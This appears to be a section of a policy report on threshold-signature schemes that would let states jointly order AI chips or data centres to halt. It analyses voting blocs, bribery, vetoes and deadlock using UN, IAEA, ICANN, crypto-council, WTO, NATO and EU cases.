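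### Are Assembly votes too cheap?

Assembly resolutions on these subjects aren't binding, so a government can vote for talks on autonomous weapons and still buy them. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that such votes predict which states would sign an order to shut down a data centre.

The talks support the sceptic's view. After 164 states had backed progress towards an agreement on autonomous weapons, negotiators met in November 2026 and agreed mainly to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the result and left open whether any future measures would be binding.

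Votes with little at stake could mislead in either direction. A state may simply follow its regional group when the outcome doesn't affect it, but might decide independently if it stood to lose something from a halt. The Assembly record would then overstate ρ for halt orders. However, a great power has little reason to use money or threats to influence a resolution that changes nothing. If it saves that pressure for decisions that matter, ρ will be higher on halt orders than the Assembly record suggests.

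Votes on Iran at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, are a better test because they have consequences. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors can report a country to the UN Security Council. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. In November 2025 it demanded more information by 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions. In June 2026 it adopted another resolution on Iran by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to the Egyptian outlet فيتو, in *مجلس محافظي الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية يعتمد قرارًا بشأن الملف النووي الإيراني* (2026).

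In that last resolution, the IAEA Board told Iran to let inspectors into its nuclear sites and account for its near-weapons-grade uranium, but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Ynetnews, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access*, 2026). The Board did so later that year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

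Russia and China opposed both of the 2025 resolutions. Burkina Faso joined them in June and Niger in November. Some of the Board's members change every autumn, so the steady totals don't prove that the same states kept voting the same way. Still, the Board split into a Western-led group of about twenty, three opponents and ten or so abstainers both before and after a change of membership and a war. The two Security Council votes on Iran's sanctions relief were just as steady.

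On this evidence, states still tend to vote with their groups when the stakes are high. The Board decides most questions by a majority of those voting yes or no, so the three opponents were easily outvoted. Abstentions could matter more under an m-of-n threshold. If each yes vote had been a key signature, the resolutions would have had 19, 19 and 21 signatures out of 35, enough for a bare majority of 18 but not for a two-thirds threshold of 24. The abstaining governments might have chosen differently if abstaining had protected Iran.

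Few states are also willing to sacrifice much to defend Iran. An order against an American or Chinese data centre would put far more pressure on the states in the middle, so designers should probably plan for a higher ρ than these votes imply.

### What a vote is worth

The best-known evidence on such pressure concerns foreign aid. Ten of the Security Council's fifteen seats rotate among states that serve two-year terms. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid countries received while holding one of these seats with the aid they received at other times. American aid rose by 59% and UN aid by 8%.

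The extra aid arrived around the time a country joined the Council and disappeared around the time it left. Countries popular with Washington might be more likely to win election, but long-standing friendship can't easily explain that timing. A typical developing country could expect about $16 million more from the United States in an ordinary year on the Council and about $45 million more in a year when the Council was prominent in the news.

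Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland (2009) tested the idea on the IMF in *Global Horse Trading*. In data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, temporary Council members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes, and there was some evidence that their loans carried fewer conditions. The same economists found that temporary members also received more World Bank projects.

All this shows that somebody values the seats, but not that the money changed any votes, because a country might have voted with the United States anyway. Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele (2008) tested this in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, using voting data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. They found that American aid did buy support in the Assembly, mainly when it came as grants or general budget support.

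Donors can also punish states for how they vote. In November 1990 Yemen voted in the Security Council against authorizing force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the United States cut off an aid programme worth about $70 million.

Most of these studies concern poor countries, and some likely holders of AI keys are rich. Sixteen million dollars would not sway the Netherlands, but access to advanced chips or a security guarantee might. One large data centre costs billions of dollars, so its owner could afford to offer far more than a typical increase in aid. The owner also might not need to buy many votes. In the example of blocs of 7, 5 and 3, the largest bloc needs only one vote from outside to reach m = 8.

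Bribery of this kind would hardly show up in an average correlation, because a state could vote independently for years and then sell the one signature that mattered. Threshold signatures that conceal who signed would not prevent the sale, since the state could show the buyer its own part of the signature.

### Who holds the internet's root key

Shared keys already protect some valuable systems, whose designers have had to decide what makes two key holders independent. One such system is the root zone, the top level of the directory that turns internet names into numerical addresses. A master key signs the root zone's other keys so that computers can detect forged entries. The nonprofit ICANN is responsible for the master key through its affiliate PTI, which performs the IANA functions.

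Using the key requires three of seven "Crypto Officers", according to IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy*. They must come from separate organizations with no affiliation to ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Each of the two sites has seven officers, and another seven people hold smart cards for recovering a backup of the key after a disaster.

The officers are unpaid volunteers. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for as much cultural and geographic diversity as its other requirements allow, and makes anyone who has served for more than five years eligible for compulsory retirement. An officer who can't attend at least one ceremony a year may be dismissed. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says more than three officers are called to each ceremony in case of travel problems such as delayed flights.

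The fourteen current officers live in thirteen countries, from Chile to Zimbabwe, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. No country has more than one officer at either site. But three of the seven at each site live in NATO countries: Sweden, the Czech Republic and the United States at one, and Germany, Sweden and Iceland at the other. If these officers took orders from their governments, and those governments acted as a bloc, the bloc would have exactly the three officers it needed at each site.

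There is no sign that ICANN's key holders act for their governments. ICANN chose them as members of a technical community, and its rules screen them for ties to the companies that run the root zone. People holding keys to AI hardware on behalf of states would act for their governments by design, so a scheme that copied ICANN's 3-of-7 rule would lack the independence that makes the rule work.

The officers' keys also open safe-deposit boxes inside ICANN's facilities, both of which are in the United States. If the US government closed the buildings, holders in thirteen countries couldn't use the key. For AI keys, it would be safer for each state to sign on its own territory.

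### One signature short

Key holders that look separate can be compromised together. Moving funds out of the Ronin network, built for the online game *Axie Infinity*, required five of nine keys, and the game's developer, Sky Mavis, held four. Another organization, which held a fifth, had once let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, and the permission remained in place after the arrangement ended. In March 2022 thieves gained control of all five keys and took cryptocurrency worth roughly $600 million.

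Ronin's threshold of five satisfied the basic condition, b < m ≤ n − b, and was the only value that could when one holder had four of the nine keys. But it left no margin, and one forgotten permission gave whoever controlled those four keys the use of a fifth. Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight, which made theft harder but let any two refusals stop a withdrawal. A small state that let an ally sign for it during a crisis could create the same weakness as the forgotten permission.

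L2BEAT, a group that assesses networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, has a rule aimed at this problem. Many of these networks have a "security council" whose members hold keys that can change the software. According to the documentation of Base, a network run by Coinbase, a network needs a council of at least eight members and a threshold of at least 75% to reach L2BEAT's Stage 1. Enough of the members must also come from outside the main operator to block a decision.

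With twelve members and a threshold of nine, four refusals block a decision, so L2BEAT's rule requires at least four outsiders. The operator can hold the other eight keys, which are too few to approve a decision alone but enough to block any decision. The rule therefore enforces only the first half of the condition, b < m. That makes sense for a council whose main danger is a malicious software change, but in a scheme for AI hardware, an operator's veto could keep a dangerous training run going.

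Scroll's Security Council also requires nine of twelve signatures, but with a stricter limit of two members from any one organization and its affiliates. At least five organizations must therefore agree to act, while two can be enough to block. Celo, another network, proposed requiring six of eight signatures from each of two groups, which amounts to a quorum from each bloc.

Outsiders can still fail together. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes the Starknet network, where any three of twelve council members can step in if the main operator stops working. Stepping in takes substantial computing infrastructure, and L2BEAT doubts that the council could get it running in time, so all twelve could be stuck for the same reason. If each member were instead unavailable one time in five, independently of the others, the chance of having fewer than three available would be about one in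 220,000. Key-holding states that bought their signing equipment from one supplier would run a similar risk of failing together, even if they were bitter rivals.

Independent checking also takes time. L2BEAT's *Security councils in practice* reports that one council whose members verify proposals carefully needs at least 24 hours on average to act. A state that insists on examining the evidence itself contributes an independent judgement to the vote, but it also delays the halt.

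Checking a signer's identity cannot establish whether they are free to refuse. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a proposal for another of these networks, notes that a council member with a verified name may still be someone else's proxy. Scroll can at least ask its members who employs them. Treaty negotiators would have to decide whether a defence pact, a foreign military base or a large debt makes two governments affiliates. Many of the states whose keys would matter most have such ties to the United States or China.

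## How often vetoes and consensus rules block action

When many key-holding states have ties to the United States or China, a high threshold could let either camp block most decisions. Critics of high thresholds expect lasting deadlock, while supporters expect states to bargain until they reach decisions all can accept. Both outcomes have occurred in several international bodies that have worked by veto or consensus for decades. In the five cases below, one or two governments held up, or threatened to hold up, something most of the others wanted.

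| Case | Rule | Who blocked | How long | What the others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council: investigating chemical attacks in Syria | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Russia | From 2017; the Council never restored the investigation | Gave the job to another body |
| Conference on Disarmament: material for nuclear weapons | Consensus of 65 | Pakistan | Since 2009 | Negotiated other treaties elsewhere |
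| WTO: appeal judges | Consensus of 166 | United States | No new appeals heard since December 2019 | Some set up their own appeals |
| NATO: Sweden's membership | Every member must ratify | Türkiye and Hungary | 20 months from signing to entry | Made concessions |
| EU: frozen Russian assets | Unanimity of 27, every six months | Hungary threatened to | Until December 2025 | Changed the legal basis |

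### One veto rule, different decades

The Security Council's five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes by 7 April 2026, according to SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of these, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. Russia cast two more in September and October, and China one, so the total is at least 323.

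Some vetoes only delayed a decision. Sixty of the 320 vetoes blocked a country's application to join the UN, but Mongolia, vetoed in 1955, and Bangladesh, vetoed in 1972, both became members within six years.

Vetoes in the UN Security Council stopped ten draft resolutions in the whole of the 1990s and 37 between 2015 and 2024, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the non-profit Security Council Report. The veto rule was the same in both periods, but in the 1990s the United States had no serious rival. A threshold that works well when the major powers get along may therefore fail when they don't, which is when a shared key scheme for AI would matter most.

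In September 2013, a month after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, the UN Security Council unanimously ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons under a plan negotiated by the United States and Russia. International teams removed or destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In 2015, the Council also set up a joint investigation with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who was behind further attacks.

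The investigators blamed several of those attacks on the Syrian government, Russia's ally. In October and November 2017 Russia vetoed three drafts that would have extended the investigation, and the investigation shut down. The following April, after a suspected attack in the town of Douma, Russia vetoed a draft that would have created a replacement. Days later, the United States led missile strikes on Syria.

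In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed only two thirds of those voting, so Russia could not block it. OPCW investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks, including the one in Douma. But only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions, and Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over Syria's chemical weapons there in February 2017.

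Russia's veto therefore protected its ally from punishment by the Council but could not keep the facts from becoming public. Since 2011 Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria, and China joined it on ten. The United States has used its veto most often to protect Israel. Its two vetoes on Gaza in 2025 defeated drafts that all 14 other members supported, as SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) records. These vetoes support the earlier worry that a named approver would also shield its allies' data centres.

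### The case the veto holders make

The permanent members have always presented the veto as a condition of their participation. In 1945 the four governments sponsoring the UN's founding conference said they could not be expected to act on a decision "in which they had not concurred". An American senator told delegates who disliked the veto that defeating it would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy.

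The UN's five-power veto was meant to fix two problems with its predecessor, the League of Nations. The first was that a major power could leave after being outvoted. In February 1933 the League's Assembly condemned Japan's occupation of Manchuria by 42 votes to one. Japan's vote didn't count, because it was a party to the dispute. A month later Japan announced that it was leaving. The second problem was that the League's Council usually needed unanimity, which led to gridlock, according to Security Council Report. The veto was meant to reassure the states whose departure would be fatal to the organization, without giving every other member a veto.

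Russia also argues that the veto should push members to compromise, and most of the time they do. From 2014 to 2023 the Council adopted 589 resolutions, 494 of them (84%) unanimously. The unanimous share fell to 65% in 2024, 61% in 2025 and 57% in the first half of 2026, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

Some proposals also deserved to fail. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain gave up on a resolution to authorize the invasion of Iraq. France had said it would veto one, and they seemed unlikely to get nine votes anyway. The invasion went ahead, and the invaders found none of the weapons stockpiles that had been their main reason for it. If the war had needed France's cryptographic signature, it could not have started. This is probably the best historical argument for a high threshold on halts, since a halt order may also rest on secret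 intelligence that turns out to be wrong.

A blocked proposal can be harder to judge when nobody knows what it would have led to. In April 2026 China and Russia vetoed a draft encouraging states to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, including by escorting merchant vessels. They said it could be read as permission to use force without clear limits. Its supporters saw it as a way to keep a vital waterway open. Because of the veto, neither side can point to the draft's results.

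### Proposals that nobody puts to a vote

In 2025 the Council adopted 44 resolutions, and vetoes stopped two drafts and two amendments. Leaving out the amendments, 96% of the drafts that were either adopted or vetoed passed. But diplomats seldom spend weeks on a draft they expect to be vetoed. If fear of a veto had kept another twenty drafts from being proposed, counting those as blocked would lower the rate to 67%.

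Nobody knows how often the threat of a veto stops a draft before it reaches a vote. Security Council Report explains that these "pocket vetoes" leave a written record only if the draft circulates as a Council document, which usually happens when its sponsors expect it to pass. One rare visible case was a May 2026 draft on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz, which apparently had 138 co-sponsors. China and Russia had concerns about it, and it never came to a vote. In the first half of 2026, the Council did not vote on any draft about Ukraine, Myanmar, Sudan or the occupied Palestinian territory.

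The Council's presidential statements are formal texts that need the agreement of all 15 members, so they give some idea of what requiring full consensus would do. The Council adopted an average of 22 a year from 2011 to 2020, eight in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. At least five other attempts failed in those six months, some after weeks of negotiation.

Veto counts can also exaggerate deadlock. Russia has complained that its opponents sometimes force a vote to make it look bad, and a state that wants to embarrass a rival does have a reason to propose a draft it expects to fail. But the counts probably understate deadlock more than they exaggerate it, because they omit drafts that were never written. A key scheme could run for years with hardly any recorded refusals because nobody had bothered to draft a halt order against an American or Chinese data centre.

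### When every member has a veto

The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, has not produced a treaty since it worked on the nuclear test ban in 1996. India blocked that treaty's text in the Conference, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. The treaty still can't take effect without India's ratification.

The Conference needs consensus even for its yearly programme of work. In 2009 its members agreed on a programme that included talks on banning new production of material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to start work, and it has opposed such talks ever since. It argues that a ban would permanently leave India with the larger stock. This is a serious security argument, and a state behind in AI could make the same one against freezing the limits on training. But the consensus rule let Pakistan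 block the negotiations themselves, where other members might have offered to deal with existing stocks.

The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons also worked by consensus. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations, so the talks will continue until 2028.

At the WTO, the United States stopped the appeals system by refusing to replace judges on the Appellate Body. US administrations of both parties have complained that the judges exceeded their mandate and created obligations that members had not agreed to. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. By mid-2025 the United States had blocked more than 85 requests to start filling the seats, a proposal backed by 130 other members.

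A state that loses a WTO trade case can now keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing it, because the appeals court has no judges. The European Union, China and others agreed in 2020 to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. More than fifty WTO members had joined by 2025, counting the EU's members separately. The arrangement works for them, but it doesn't bind the United States, which caused the problem and has not joined.

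Türkiye and Hungary delayed Sweden's entry into NATO but eventually approved it. Sweden applied in May 2022 together with Finland, and all 30 members had to ratify. Türkiye accused Sweden of sheltering Kurdish militants. Sweden tightened its terrorism laws and relaxed restrictions on arms exports, and the Turkish parliament approved its entry in January 2024. Days later, the US government approved a $23 billion sale of fighter jets and equipment to Türkiye. Hungary ratified in February, just after Sweden agreed to sell it four more fighters. Sweden joined in March, eleven months after Finland.

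A defender of consensus can call this a success, because NATO gained a member that all its governments had accepted. It also shows that a government can demand concessions when everybody needs its signature. Twenty months of bargaining is tolerable when allies are already promising to help the applicant, but it would be too slow to stop a training run that finishes in four months.

### Getting round a veto by changing the legal basis

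EU foreign policy sanctions need unanimity. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, EU countries froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets. The freeze would expire every six months unless all 27 governments renewed it, so one refusal could have released the money. Hungary repeatedly threatened to refuse.

In December 2025, EU governments banned the return of Russia's frozen central bank assets under a treaty article on economic emergencies, which allows decisions by qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia were too few to block the ban, and it does not need a renewal vote every six months. Hungary called the move unlawful. Ordinary sanctions still require unanimity.

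A week later EU leaders dropped a plan to lend the frozen money to Ukraine, mainly because Belgium, which holds most of it, feared that Russia would sue. A qualified majority could probably have approved the loan too, but most leaders were unwilling to override the country that would face the consequences. They borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine instead. States with shared keys might also be reluctant to outvote a country that hosts large data centres, at least if they expect to need its cooperation later.

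### An abstention and a missing signature

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can let a resolution pass by abstaining. In February 2025 France and Britain abstained on a resolution about Ukraine, and in November China and Russia abstained on one about Gaza. Both resolutions passed (Security Council Report, *January 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). They would have failed if they had needed signatures from all five permanent members.

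In October 2025 the UN Security Council renewed its mission in Western Sahara for a year with 11 votes in favour, none against and three abstentions, including Russia's (United Nations, *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2797 (2025)*, 2025). Algeria, which backs the territory's independence movement, did not take part. It had also chosen not to take part in the 2024 vote, which *Algeria's non-participation in 2024 Western Sahara vote is first such case* (Sievers and Daws, 2024) describes as the first case of its kind since 2001. On a chip, the three abstentions and Algeria's non-participation would all have counted as refusals.

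On 30 October 2026 an American draft on the mission again won 11 votes, but this time Russia voted no. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reports that the draft would have kept the peacekeepers until April 2027 and backed Moroccan sovereignty. A Russian draft for a plain one-year extension got three votes, with 11 abstentions. Either draft would have kept the mission for at least six more months, but its mandate expired the next day and it closed after 35 years. Licences for AI chips could lapse in the same way if two camps each signed their own version of the renewal.

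Diplomats can also change what a rule means without amending it. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which sounds as if all five must vote yes. But the Security Council has not counted abstentions as vetoes since its first years, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. In the European Union, the Hungarian prime minister left the room in December 2023 so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. A chip that requires 27 signatures will not accept 26, even if the remaining state is willing to step aside.

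The designers could add a third message, a signed abstention, that lowers the number of signatures an order needs. If an order needs approval from named governments, the chip might accept either a signature or an abstention from each. A government could then tolerate a halt without endorsing it. But it would still have to send one of the two, so a government that is cut off or undecided would block the order by doing nothing.

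States can also vote for a resolution with reservations. García (2026) reported in *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* that Latvia supported the American draft on Western Sahara but later told the General Assembly that this did not mean recognizing Moroccan sovereignty. Resolutions often pass because states can read the wording differently. An order to a chip has only one effect, so key holders could not sign some compromises that diplomats could reach.

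### Which workarounds a chip would accept

In the summer of 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the UN Security Council, which allowed the Council to back South Korea against the North. After the Soviet delegate returned and the Council deadlocked, the General Assembly adopted a procedure for responding to vetoes, called Uniting for Peace. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures, including the use of force.

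Nine Council members can refer a dispute to the Assembly, and no veto applies because the referral is procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also convene a session, though its recommendations need a two-thirds majority. The Council has made eight such referrals, most recently over Ukraine in 2022, and the Assembly has invoked the procedure five times. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused, and six months later the Council of Europe, a separate organization, created one.

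Governments could act on that recommendation with their own money and staff, but they could not act on a recommendation to halt a data centre if the chip required signatures that it never received. The system would have an equivalent of Uniting for Peace only if its designers built one in, for example by letting twelve of fifteen states override a missing approver after thirty days. A great power could then delay a decision but no longer veto it.

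A milder reform, from 2022, requires the Assembly to debate each veto within ten working days unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Permanent members don't have to speak at the debate, but by March 2026 every one that had cast a veto had chosen to do so. The debate does not override the veto, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) notes. It has not made vetoes rarer either, and the seven drafts vetoed in 2024 were the most since 1986. A key treaty could easily copy this requirement, but public embarrassment seems a weak restraint on a state protecting something it values.

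States could still form coalitions outside the body and agree on stricter limits for their own chips, as some WTO members agreed on an appeals process for disputes among themselves. But the data centre that worried them would probably belong to a state that stayed out. They could also cut off the data centre's supply of chips or attack it. Those options need no signatures, so a high threshold could make them more likely.

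The EU's way around a veto, changing a measure's legal basis, transfers best to m-of-n signing. States that lacked the signatures for a halt could lower the training limit instead, if that required fewer signatures. A chip could not detect that they were misusing the lower threshold, whereas a court can rule that governments have misused an emergency article.

The UN Charter requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but this rule is often neglected. Members complied eight times between 1946 and 1951. One scholar found 16 cases between 1952 and 1990 in which they didn't, and compliance since 1960 has been extremely rare. A chip could apply such a rule more reliably by ignoring the key of the state where the hardware is registered. It would still count the keys of that state's allies, though, and the UN rule wouldn't have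 blocked Russia's vetoes on Syria or America's on Israel.

### Obey, leave or obstruct

Recent cases suggest that an outvoted power may do more damage by staying in an organization than by leaving it, as Japan left the League. Russia and China rejected the return of UN sanctions on Iran and don't recognize the committee that oversees those sanctions. The Security Council appoints the heads of all its committees as a package. Because members could not agree on the Iran committee, none of the committees had a chair in the first half of 2026, the longest such gap since records began in 1979. In September, Russia and China also vetoed an American draft to extend expert monitoring of the sanctions, which had 11 votes in favour (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

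With shared keys, an outvoted state could not ignore a valid halt order, but it could still withhold its signature from other actions. Suppose a halt needs eight of fifteen signatures and the licences that keep all chips running need twelve. Ten states halt a data centre belonging to the bloc of five. The bloc cannot reverse the order, but it can refuse to sign the next round of licences. The other ten states are then two signatures short, and every chip in the world stops. A moderate threshold for halts is therefore of little use if the losing side can retaliate by blocking an action with a higher threshold.

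A great power can also foresee this before it joins. When the United States was in the minority at the WTO, it could keep paying its dues while maintaining its tariffs and blocking the appointment of judges. Hardware that enforces every valid order would not let a member defy decisions this way, so reluctant states would be more likely to stay out from the start or keep some unmonitored chips in reserve.

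### What the votes imply for m

The three drafts vetoed in 2026 on Hormuz, Iran and Western Sahara each received 11 of 15 votes. If those votes had been signatures with equal keys, a threshold of 11 would have passed all three drafts and a threshold of 12 would have stopped them. A threshold of 12 can therefore be as obstructive as a great-power veto, even though no state can block action alone. Blocking takes four missing signatures, which could come from two determined opponents and two governments that prefer not to take sides.

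By contrast, the Gaza drafts that the United States vetoed had 14 votes and would have passed at any threshold short of unanimity. Similarly, only one or two states held out in several of the consensus cases. Moving from unanimity to 13 of 15 would therefore overcome one or two objectors, but not a bloc of three or more. These counts are only a guide, because a government that abstains when it knows a veto is coming might choose differently if its signature decided the matter.

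This suggests a threshold for halts of at most 11 of 15 if the states want to be able to act against one major power and its closest partner. The bloc condition gives the same maximum when the largest bloc holds four keys, and a lower one when the largest bloc holds more. These limits don't help if the major powers refuse to join without a veto. The Security Council exists partly because its founders believed the major powers would refuse.

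The longest blockages, at the WTO, in the Conference on Disarmament and in the Council's committees, came from a state withholding consent from a routine step, such as appointing a judge or adopting a programme of work, even though members had already agreed on what the body was for. This pattern has little to do with the level of m, and much of the blockage was avoidable. If the WTO's judges had stayed in office until their successors arrived, one country could not have left the court without judges.

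A shared key scheme could apply the same idea to inspectors, signing equipment and budgets, which would all continue until m states signed a change. But the first appointments would then be very hard to undo. The United States believed that the WTO's judges were rewriting its obligations, and under such a rule it would have had to put up with them or persuade 165 other members that it was right.
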